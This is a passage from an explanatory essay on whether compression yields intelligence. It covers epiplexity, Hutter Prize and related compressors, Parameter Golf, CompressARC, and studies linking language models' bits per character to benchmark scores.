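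They also warn that a good overall compression rate doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in each context. In the film-review example, a compressor that comes within 1% of the ideal on the combined file could still use about 10,000 more bits than the ideal, as many as it takes to encode Y by itself. It could therefore compress the text very well and learn nothing about the labels. The same is true of any subject that makes up a small share of the training data, as hazardous subjects presumably do.

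The constants are another weak point. Legg and Hutter expect them to be small for any reasonable machine, but if a different choice of machine added 100,000 bits to every program, the error bound for the 1,000-bit source would rise from 347 to about 35,000. That increase would be harmless over trillions of symbols but would make the bound useless over a few thousand. A bad choice of machine is a bigger problem for agents than for predictors. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it eventually corrects a bad starting assumption, while an agent may avoid the actions that would have shown it was wrong. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine for Legg and Hutter's measure "highly nontrivial".

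Finally, gradient descent, the standard training method, is a much weaker search than trying every program. It starts from random weights and makes small adjustments that reduce the loss. Kim considers it unsettled whether this is a good way to find simple programs, though he takes the success of neural networks as a sign that it is. It certainly misses some simple programs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. For rule 30, an automaton whose patterns look random, the models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. A few lines of code solve this exactly, but the models made no progress.

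### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

By Kolmogorov's measure, the later rows of rule 30 add almost no information to the starting row, but to the language models they were noise. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on how much computation the learner has. Among all the programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, take the one that minimizes the total description length:

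$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

The total is the size of the model plus the expected code length of the data given the model. Finzi and colleagues call the size of the best model, |P*|, the epiplexity of the data. The expected code length under that model is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to a learner with this much computation. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a program that gives every string the same probability is short and can't be improved on. An endless repetition of 01 has little of either. A very short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom generator, but that output still counts as noise because no fast program can exploit that fact.

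Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much each has learned. Counting the bits in the weights would greatly overstate this, since a network with billions of weights can have learned very little. In their simpler method, an imagined sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch of data using the network's current predictions, and both sides then train on that batch. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the same data with the final network, is an estimate of the information in the network.

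Suppose the loss on four successive batches is 10, 6, 5 and 4 bits per token, and the final network would need 4 bits per token for all of them. The differences are 6, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 9. With a million tokens in each batch, the estimate is 9 million bits. This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for random data, because the loss stays flat, and small for trivial data, because the loss drops at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

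This estimate is only a heuristic, because the subtraction relies on symmetry of information, which can fail under time limits. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which trains a second network on samples generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically gives values several times smaller, but it ranks datasets in much the same way. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they also prove that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. The logarithm of a trillion is only about 40, so the evidence that natural data contain far more structure comes from measurement, not theory.

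### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three cases in which classical information theory seems to contradict experience with machine learning.

In both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories, a deterministic process can't create information beyond the few bits needed to describe it. Yet AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started from the rules of chess and played against itself until its network held megabytes of useful knowledge. When computation is limited, the rules are no longer equivalent to the knowledge, because deriving the knowledge from them takes thousands of hours on specialized processors. The cellular automata show that the amount of learnable structure depends on the process. Rule 15 produces simple repetition, which the language models learned almost at once. Rule 30's output was effectively noise to the models. Rule 54 is just as short,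 but its patterns are complex and partly predictable, so the loss fell slowly and the measured epiplexity was high.

A second classical result is that the total information in a dataset does not depend on its order. In practice, though, language models compress English better from left to right than in reverse. A file of passwords and their hashes is a more extreme case, since it is much easier to predict when each password comes before its hash.

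The third puzzle is whether a model trained to imitate data can learn anything that wasn't used to produce it. Sutskever's example of a murder mystery suggests that it can, even though no model can have a lower expected loss than the true source of the data. To predict the culprit's name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the culprit first and then planted the clues.

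Finzi and colleagues tested this with sequences of eight symbols, in which a table gave the probability of each symbol following another. They showed the model part of each table and hid the rest. To reach the lowest loss, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, although the program that generated the sequences only looked up the probabilities and estimated nothing.

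### More structure than the rules contain

Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules fit into a few lines of code, and anyone with enough computing power can predict the grid by applying them repeatedly.

A learner without enough computation to simulate every step has to find shortcuts. Some groups of cells stay still, some blink, and some, called gliders, travel across the grid. A learner that recognizes these objects, knows their speeds, and knows what happens when they collide can predict much of what comes next. But describing the objects and their collisions takes far more bits than describing the grid's rules. The learner with less computation therefore needs a larger model and learns more structure than the rules contain.

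Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. Their evidence comes from rule 54, which also produces gliders. They compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. With limited computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as the computation budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best model fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had probably learned the simple rule and begun to apply it repeatedly.

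They expect such reversals to be rare for natural data. Perhaps a short program could reproduce human writing by simulating physics from the beginning, but nobody could ever run it. A practical learner has to rely on grammar, facts, motives and other higher-level regularities. This limit on computation is a better reason than Solomonoff's theorem to expect a text predictor to acquire concepts that people would recognize, since an ideal predictor could do without them.

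### Worse loss, better transfer

If the amount a model learns depends on the data as well as on the final loss, a model with a worse loss might still have learned more. Finzi and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained some models on each game's moves followed by its final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Predicting the final position from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, while predicting the moves from the final position requires working out how the game could have reached it.

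Putting the position first led to a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. The gap disappeared when the models were trained with little compute, presumably because they then learned only surface patterns that both versions of the data share. Finzi and colleagues then trained the models further on two new tasks. The models were about equally accurate on chess puzzles, which ask for the best move, but the model with the higher loss was clearly better at judging which side is ahead and by how much. So the model that compressed its data less well did as well or better on the new tasks. This is one experiment in one game, but it shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean more useful learning when the data differ, even if only in order.

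The differences between kinds of data are larger. Finzi and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens of web text, chess games and small images from CIFAR-5M. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, and over 99% of their information was random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, but even in text, structure was only a tiny share of the total information. Language also had more epiplexity than images and video in an extrapolation to a trillion tokens of each, based on published scaling laws (formulas that predict the loss from model size and amount of data). This may help explain why pretraining on text has produced broader abilities than pretraining on images.

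### Choosing data for structure

If epiplexity measures something useful, choosing data with more of it should produce better models. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They first trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest usable parts of the Pile, a collection of training text. Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity tended to do better on seven language tasks (correlation 0.88, p = 0.05), but with only five data points, this is suggestive at best.

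Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which forecasts how the loss on each source of text will fall and samples more from the sources that should add the most epiplexity. They compared it with sampling without selection and with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources whose loss is falling quickly. All the models trained on 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text.

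| Average accuracy on ten tasks | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

At the smaller size, EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point, which is more than the variation between training runs. These gains are modest, the models are small, and Su and colleagues optimize only a stand-in for epiplexity. They also found that simpler choices can matter more. A model trained only on the largest part of the Pile, ordinary web pages, beat one trained with ADO on the whole collection.

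In another experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for generating text with high epiplexity, then trained a second copy on that text. After fine-tuning, the second copy averaged 76.7 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. Most of this gain didn't depend on the reward, since training on text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0. But the extra training also made the model worse at predicting real web text, by about 0.15 bits per token. As in the chess experiment, better results on new tasks came with worse compression, this time of the kind of text the original model was trained on.

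The loss is still informative. On a fixed dataset, more computation usually lowers it and increases the structure that a model has learned. Comparisons between models trained on different data are much less reliable, because two models can reach the same loss on their own data after learning very different amounts of structure. Epiplexity would help with such comparisons, but it measures only the amount of structure learned, which could come from chess, chemistry or computer code. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

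## What programs built only to compress can do

The language models described so far owe much of their breadth to developers who chose data and designs with broad ability in mind. For twenty years, other programmers have written software whose only purpose is to compress one file. If a compression objective alone could produce broad ability, their programs should show some sign of it.

### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

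Two contests use a file called enwik9. According to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, it is the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. The file includes XML tags and formatting codes as well as the articles.

Mahoney's own contest, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus the zipped decompressor, and entrants may use as much time and hardware as they like. Mahoney set it up to encourage research in AI and language processing. In his example from speech recognition, "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound much alike, and a program needs a model of English to determine which is more probable. A text compressor needs the same kind of model to give the more probable phrase the shorter code.

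The Hutter Prize started in 2006 with the first tenth of this file and now uses all of it. Its *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* treats Wikipedia as a snapshot of what people know, so the best possible compressor of it should "understand" all of that knowledge. The smallest improvement that counts is 1%, which earns €5,000.

Hutter Prize entrants submit a program that produces an archive, and the archive must recreate enwik9 exactly without any other input. The score is the size of the archive plus the size of the program. The program's size counts because an entrant could otherwise hide the whole file inside the decompressor and submit an almost empty archive. The score is in effect an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of enwik9. The software can use 10 GB of memory but no graphics processor, and it must finish within about 49 hours on one of the test machines.

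The listed record is fx2-cmix, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted in September 2024. The program takes up 441,463 bytes and the archive 110,351,665 (Bowery, 2024, *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*). The total is about 110.8 million bytes, or 0.886 bits per byte. This is only 5% below the 2019 baseline for this file. Progress may speed up, since Bowery (2026) mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*.

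### How the winning programs predict

Bellard (2019) explains in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors use neural networks mostly to mix the statistics of a large number of hand-coded models. Each of these small models uses one kind of context, such as the last three letters, the previous word, or the same column in the row above, to estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1. The notes for *fx-cmix*, which won the prize in February 2024, describe 30 main predictors with contexts for links, tables, brackets, quotations and lists.

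A mixer then combines the estimates. If predictor i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, a standard mixer computes

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This amounts to raising each predictor's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Suppose one predictor gives odds of 9 to 1 that the next bit is a 1, another gives 3 to 2, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The combined odds are about 6.8 to 1, or a probability of 87%. If the bit is a 1, encoding it takes 0.2 bits. Before the next bit, the mixer slightly raises the weights of the predictors that gave a 1 better than even odds, with the largest increases for those that gave the highest odds. The mixer is therefore a very small neural network that minimizes the same loss as a language model.

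Other gains come from rearranging the file before compressing it. The notes for *fx2-cmix* list a dictionary step, a Wikipedia-specific transformation, some language processing and a new order for the articles.

Such a program learns largely a set of counts and a set of weights from enwik9. The counts record what followed each context, and the weights determine how much each count matters. The program can predict "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" if similar phrases have already appeared, but it has little ability to combine facts from different articles or work through a problem in several steps. Recent versions also contain a tiny general-purpose network, which has 256 cells in *cmix-obias*, an entry from August 2026.

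The judgement that these programs lack general ability rests on how they work, because nobody designed them to answer questions or write code and the contests don't test for it. Their designers aren't sure what the programs have learned. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, says it is unclear whether the winners exploit syntax, meaning or only formatting, and suspects that recent entries fit enwik9 too closely. The rules allow a program to fail on any file except enwik9.

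### A transformer that learns while it compresses

A more flexible model can compress the same file further. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) reduced enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder, which is about 4.9% smaller than the total for fx2-cmix. Its only predictor is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The first three rows below come from Bellard's *NNCP* page, and all the totals include the decompressor.

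| Program | Total size in bytes | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 322,630,796 | 2.58 |
| xz | 197,368,568 | 1.58 |
| cmix v19 | 111,694,417 | 0.894 |
| fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | 0.843 |

The transformer has 163 million weights. At four bytes each they would take up about 650 MB, six times as much as everything else, so tufazip doesn't send them. Instead, the compressor and decompressor start with the same network and train it in the same way on each stretch of text as they process it. Finzi and colleagues use this scheme to estimate how much a network has learned.

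A network that starts from random weights predicts badly at first, so the early text compresses poorly. He therefore trained a smaller model beforehand, with 34 million weights, and compressed it to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per weight. The full network's twelve layers start as copies of the smaller model's two layers and then change independently. Storing the smaller model adds 0.035 bits per byte to the total, so it has to save more than that to be worthwhile.

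Tufazip also takes far more computing power than Hutter's rules allow. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that it needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week to compress the file, and the same to restore it. Tufazip ranked second on Mahoney's benchmark when He submitted it in September 2026. By late November, according to Downing, a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, though none relied on a neural network alone.

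A transformer can in principle acquire general skills from text, but this one is trained on very little. Enwik9 contains roughly 250 million tokens, at about four bytes per token. Su and colleagues trained slightly smaller networks on sixty times as much text, and those averaged only about 39% on language tasks. He calls compression of one file "a limited measure of intelligence".

### Charging for the model

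Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* accepts that counting the model's size toward the compressed total prevents cheating, but argues that it also excludes the scale at which modern AI improves. A larger model has to save at least as many bits as it adds. Suppose a model is 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits more on every byte of text. It would have to compress 800 terabytes of text (8 trillion ÷ 0.01 = 800 trillion bytes) to offset its extra size. On enwik9 it would save only 1.25 MB, which would be enough to win the Hutter Prize if the extra terabyte didn't count.

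Tsai (2026) had the same problem with ready-made language models. Tsai reports compressing enwik9 to 8.5% of its original size without counting the model's size, but the best result with the model included was about 18%. The total for fx2-cmix is 11%.

However, tufazip shows that counting the program's size in the score doesn't by itself rule out large networks. It mainly keeps programs from using knowledge from the rest of the web, books or code, because they have to learn nearly everything from one gigabyte of text. The time limit and the ban on graphics processors rule out large networks, since even a modest transformer takes days of computing on powerful hardware to learn from enwik9. Gwern's complaint is therefore as much about limits on data and computation as about the scoring formula.

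Gwern would let entrants train on anything and then test how well their frozen models predict later changes to Wikipedia, which they can't have memorized. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for the bits saved beyond what those predictions achieve. Such a contest would no longer let people with skill but little money compete, which Bowery values.

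If Gwern is right, we can learn little about large language models from the failure of prize-winning compressors to become generally intelligent. But their failure does show that compressing a broad encyclopedia well, by the standards of these contests, doesn't require general intelligence.

### Sixteen megabytes and plenty of text

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, in March and April 2026, kept the models small but gave them far more varied text. Entrants had ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a language model on a collection of web pages. The weights and training code had to fit into 16 MB, but their size within that limit didn't affect the score. Models were scored in bits per byte on pages they hadn't seen, so memorizing the training pages was of little use. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, and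 the vast majority of them mentioned using AI coding agents.

*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell from a baseline of 1.2244 to 1.058 at the deadline. OpenAI later accepted another entry that scored 1.057.

| Dates | Best score | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–23 March | 1.224 to 1.12 | better scoring method, 6-bit weights |
| 23 March–22 April | 1.12 to 1.064 | larger vocabulary, repeated use of the same layers |
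| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | tables of short sequences, adaptation during the test |

Some of the early progress came from changing how text was scored rather than changing the model. The baseline scored text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the first tokens of each block with almost no context. Overlapping the blocks gave every scored token 960 tokens of context and lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the total improvement. Storing weights in six bits instead of eight then freed about 4 MB, which entrants used for wider layers and two more layers.

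Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of submissions with and without each technique. Most differences nearly vanished among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10. The clear exception was n-gram backoff, which adds a table of how often a token or byte follows a given short sequence and uses shorter sequences when longer ones are missing. It was associated with an advantage of 0.080 even among these strong submissions.

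That figure is suspiciously large. If the submissions without the technique averaged less than 1.10, those with it averaged less than 1.02, which is better than any score OpenAI verified. So the estimate must depend heavily on unverified scores. OpenAI also says that some entries outside the rules had unusually strong scores, and that other people's agents copied those entries. Among verified entries, the final improvement, from 1.061 to 1.058, came from models that adapted their weights to the test text as they processed it.

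The small models compressed text surprisingly well. A score of 1.06 would be about four-fifths of the way from gzip's result on Greene's news articles to Qwen3-14B's 0.60. Qwen3-14B's weights take up nearly 900 times as much space as a Parameter Golf entry. The comparison is rough, because web pages and news articles aren't equally predictable. Still, it suggests that spelling, common phrases and basic grammar account for most of the saving, and that many of the abilities people care about depend on the last few tenths of a bit of improvement.

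### Solving a puzzle by describing it briefly

CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, comes closest to getting intelligent behaviour from compression with almost no data. It attempts ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two guesses at the second grid of a new pair. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning at every wall.

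In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) look for a short program that prints the whole puzzle and can put anything in the missing grid. Storing every grid separately would make the program long, so a shorter one would apply the same rule to every pair of grids and would probably fill in the missing grid correctly.

Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC trains a small neural network instead. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into probabilities for the colour of each cell in every grid. Training adjusts both the network and the distribution q from which z comes, in order to minimize

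$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \sum_{\text{known cells}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(\text{correct colour})}$$

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify z, starting from standard random noise N(0, I). The second is the number needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids. The missing grid doesn't appear in the formula, so the network can output anything for it. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes, CompressARC submits the grids the network has produced most often.

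Liao and Gu followed this process on a puzzle where each box's colour depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. After 50 steps, the network had copied the lines between the boxes. After 200, it was producing blobs of colour within those lines, and after 350, it had matched most colours to the correct directions. By the end, z retained only the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

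CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles with 76,000 weights, no pretraining and no data except the puzzle itself. A standard image network under the same restrictions solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this degree of generalization remarkable, and Liao and Gu won third place in the contest's paper awards. Other approaches scored much higher, though on different test sets. A brute-force search for rules solved 40%, and OpenAI's o3, trained on internet-scale data, solved 87.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4% and the 2025 winner scored 24%, according to ARC Prize.

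Part of this success comes from the network's design rather than the objective. Liao and Gu designed the layers by hand for these puzzles, and used the training puzzles to improve the design. The network treats colours as interchangeable, for example, and has operations that move information across the grid in eight directions. Liao and Gu believe that each of its abilities, such as cropping or joining dots with lines, comes from particular layers. The network can't count, rotate shapes, repeat an operation many times or simulate an agent.

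CompressARC also leaves the network's weights out of the length it minimizes, which Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". Ten grids of 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours, take about 30,000 bits to store uncompressed. The network's 76,000 weights would take more than twice as much, even at one bit each. So CompressARC doesn't really find a short program for a single puzzle, though the pressure to keep z simple does help it find rules.

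### Does a zip program understand anything?

A zip program can shrink a physics textbook without knowing any physics, which is an obvious counterexample to equating compression with understanding. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) answer this objection without equating the two. On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes the subject more predictable and therefore more compressible.

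Queloz and Beckmann reply that a zip program does respond to real patterns, namely repeated strings and common symbols, but these are patterns in the text, not in what the text describes. Their main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, which he recorded over two decades. A stenographer could shorten the catalogue by abbreviating recurring terms. Johannes Kepler could shorten it by working out the planets' orbits and storing a few numbers for each, and only his method predicts where Venus will be next month. They call compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can shorten the same data.

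This is a good defence of their view of understanding, but it weakens any inference from file size to ability. If shorthand and astronomy can both shorten the catalogue, its final size doesn't show which one shortened it. Much of what fx2-cmix does with links, tables and article order looks like shorthand. But the division isn't always neat. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a model of English grammar captures a much deeper structure than a table of word sequences, although both describe text and not the world.

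Changing the notation would be one way to tell the two apart. Kepler's laws would still work if someone copied Brahe's records into a different alphabet, whereas the stenographer would have to start again. A similar test would be to give a compressor new articles on familiar subjects without Wikipedia's formatting. If most of its advantage over gzip disappeared, it had probably learned more about Wikipedia's format than about the subjects.

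### Data, model and scale

All these systems minimize a code length or something close to it, so the differences in what they can do must come from something other than the objective. The data determine which subjects a compressor can learn about. A model trained only on enwik9 is unlikely to program well, however closely it fits the file, because an encyclopedia contains little code.

The type of model determines which regularities it can represent. With more time, a table of letter sequences would get more accurate counts, but it still couldn't reason. Parameter Golf suggests that a flexible model also needs enough space and training time. Its entrants trained transformers on varied text, but with only 16 MB and ten minutes, the models could capture little beyond the most common patterns.

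Built-in knowledge and training data can replace each other to some extent. CompressARC needs hardly any data because people built knowledge of the puzzles into its design. Large language models have much less built in and make up for it with trillions of tokens. Nobody in these projects varied data, model type and scale one at a time while testing for general ability, so we can't tell from the results how much of each is enough.

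A new Hutter Prize record would therefore give safety evaluators no particular reason to worry, even if it beat the current one by a wide margin. The same drop in bits per byte would matter more in a large, flexible model whose training text covers hazardous subjects.

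## Whether models that compress better score better

Large language models are easier to test for general ability than the programs that win compression contests. Researchers can count the bits a model needs to encode a text and then test the same model on knowledge, programming and mathematics. If step 3 of the argument is right, models that need fewer bits should score higher on these tests.

### Thirty-one models on fresh text

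In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models that compress better score better. They compared 31 base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, including several generations of Meta's Llama. Each model compressed text written or collected between June and October 2023, which it was unlikely to have seen in training. They then compared the bits per character with the model's average score on benchmarks from the same area as the text.

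| Text compressed | Characters | Benchmarks | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 131 million | five tests of knowledge and common sense | −0.935 |
| Python code from GitHub | 98 million | three programming tests | −0.937 |
| Mathematics papers | 101 million | four mathematics tests | −0.953 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a falling straight line. When Huang and colleagues averaged across all three texts and all 12 benchmarks, the correlation was −0.93, and a model's score was typically about 3 percentage points above or below the line. Rewording a prompt can change a benchmark score by that much.

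Every model could use at most 1,900 tokens of context. Otherwise, models with longer context windows could have saved bits by using distant text, which doesn't help on benchmarks with short questions. The linear relationship also held for individual benchmarks, which Huang and colleagues hadn't expected because individual scores are noisy. The correlations ranged from −0.95 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, to −0.88 on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending to a short passage. Many models scored above 80% on HellaSwag, which left less variation to explain.

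The differences between models were large in programming. The smallest Llama-1 model needed 0.379 bits per character of Python and averaged 12.1% on the programming tests, while DeepSeek-Coder-33B needed 0.225 bits and averaged 52.0%. Size explained only part of this. CodeLlama-7B, a programming model, compressed Python better than the general-purpose Llama-2-70B (0.268 bits against 0.287) and scored slightly higher (32.7% against 30.4%) with a tenth of the parameters. Llama-2-70B, however, compressed web pages better than any other general-purpose model in the study. A claim about how well a model compresses therefore needs to specify the kind of text.

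### How much depends on what is included

The correlation became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Smaller mismatches weakened it less. For the academic exam MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. When models solved word problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone.

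The choice of models also improved the fit. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because their training data seemed to include some of the benchmark questions. The models gave fairly high probabilities to even the least predictable words in those questions. Qwen-7B and Yi-6B both needed 0.483 bits per character of mathematics, but Qwen-7B averaged 35.3% on the tests and Yi-6B only 28.0%. Leaving Qwen out seems reasonable, but its results show that a developer can raise a model's score without making it better at compressing mathematics in general.

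Huang and colleagues suspected something similar of the DeepSeek-Coder models but couldn't confirm it, so they kept those models in the analysis. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B compressed Python slightly worse than StarCoderBase, another programming model, but outscored it by 46.6% to 33.8%. So even with a correlation above 0.9 in magnitude, one model can compress slightly worse than another and still score about 13 points higher.

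The study also covers only well-trained models that could already do the tasks to some extent. Models that are close to guessing get noisy scores, which would have obscured the relation between compression and performance. Excluding them is reasonable, but it means the study can't be used to find the level of compression at which an ability first appears.

### Newer programming models

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked at more recent programming models in the same setting, with the same kind of Python tests, and found no clear correlation between compression and scores.

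Xuyang and colleagues thought the tests were partly to blame. Completing short Python functions is a small part of programming, and base models often fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as leaving a placeholder where the code should be. On one benchmark, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers contained no usable code. The team therefore briefly trained every model on up to 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers. They drew these from sources the models had probably seen already, so that the training would teach little beyond the format. Afterwards, StarCoder2-3B left only one answer empty.

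They also widened the tests to include repairing code, explaining it and predicting what it does, in several programming languages. For the compression measurement, they used 3,900 files in nine languages from projects created between May and November 2024. With these changes a close relation reappeared, but it was curved:

$$\log(\text{score}) \approx a - b \times (\text{bits per character})$$

The correlation between the two sides of the formula was −0.956. Under this formula, saving the same number of bits per character always multiplies the score by the same factor. If saving 0.05 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 30%, saving another 0.05 raises it to 45%, and another 0.05 to 67.5%. A short stretch of such a curve looks straight, which is how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result.

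If this is right, a small saving raises the score more in models that already compress well. But the curve can't keep this exact shape, because one more saving of 0.05 bits in the example would give a score of 101%. It has to level off somewhere, presumably at a point that depends on how hard the tests are. The relation also fitted scores on single tasks less well than the average score. It was loose for repairing code and for SQL, a database language, and it broke down on a benchmark of many programming languages, where OpenCoder-1.5B beat the larger OpenCoder-8B because it was better at C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues acknowledge that bits per character can't yet replace the tests.

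Their brief training step is a reasonable way to elicit what a base model can do. But these newer models showed the close relation between compression and ability only after that training, not in their raw test scores.

### Compression inside the network

A different approach is to measure the lossy summary inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called representations. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, estimated how much these representations reveal about the input token, which they call complexity, and how much they reveal about the token to be predicted, which they call expressivity. They then took the ratio:

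$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\text{expressivity}}{\text{complexity}}$$

If the representations carried 0.5 units of information about the input and 0.4 about the output, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio close to 1 means the model has discarded nearly everything about the input that doesn't help with prediction.

During the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, both quantities rose at first. Once the loss began to level off, the model slowly lost information about the input and the ratio improved. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the early phase but did not reach the later one.

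Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score, while expressivity alone had almost none (0.08). The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was how well the representations distinguished answers people preferred from answers they rejected. This measure can increase during post-training and, unlike optimality, it predicted how well models follow instructions.

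Models that keep information more selectively tend to score higher, but the relation is much weaker than the one Huang and colleagues found with code length. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests, and because Conklin and colleagues could estimate the information only for single tokens and short phrases. Their result gives some support to step 3, though it concerns a different kind of compression from the one in the training objective.

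### A measure that mostly reflects the tokenizer

In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) measure how much compression a model achieves for the computation it uses. They take the size of the original text per token, subtract the code length per token, add a constant, and divide the result by the logarithm of the computation per token. They choose the constant so that large and small models in the same series get about the same value.

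Across 49 models, the resulting score had a correlation above 0.98 with the average amount of text per token. The table shows how this affects the ranking of three models of similar size. The bits per byte can be calculated from the two preceding columns.

| Model | Text per token (bits) | Code length per token (bits) | Bits per byte | Information capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.84 | 2.822 | 0.687 | 0.178 |
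| Qwen3-8B | 33.80 | 2.868 | 0.679 | 0.205 |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.82 | 3.027 | 0.695 | 0.229 |

GLM-4-9B compresses the text slightly worse than the other two models but has the highest information capacity, because its tokens are longer and it needs fewer of them. Using fewer tokens matters for the cost of running a model, which Yuan and colleagues set out to measure, but it isn't evidence about the model's ability.

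They also found that post-training makes models worse at compressing ordinary text, and that the effect is larger in recent models, whose developers use more elaborate methods such as reinforcement learning. Those methods are meant to make models better at tasks, so a post-trained model can score higher than its base model despite compressing worse, contrary to the usual pattern.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

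Even a strong correlation allows exceptions. A stricter claim is that two models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, however they reached that loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing the loss). They say it holds as long as the training data stay the same.

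The main evidence Lourie and colleagues cite is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained on the same data got the same results at the same loss, despite differences in size, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues also ran a smaller check, in which they trained transformers with normalization layers in one of two positions. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. One design was much harder to train well, but on several easy tests both fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

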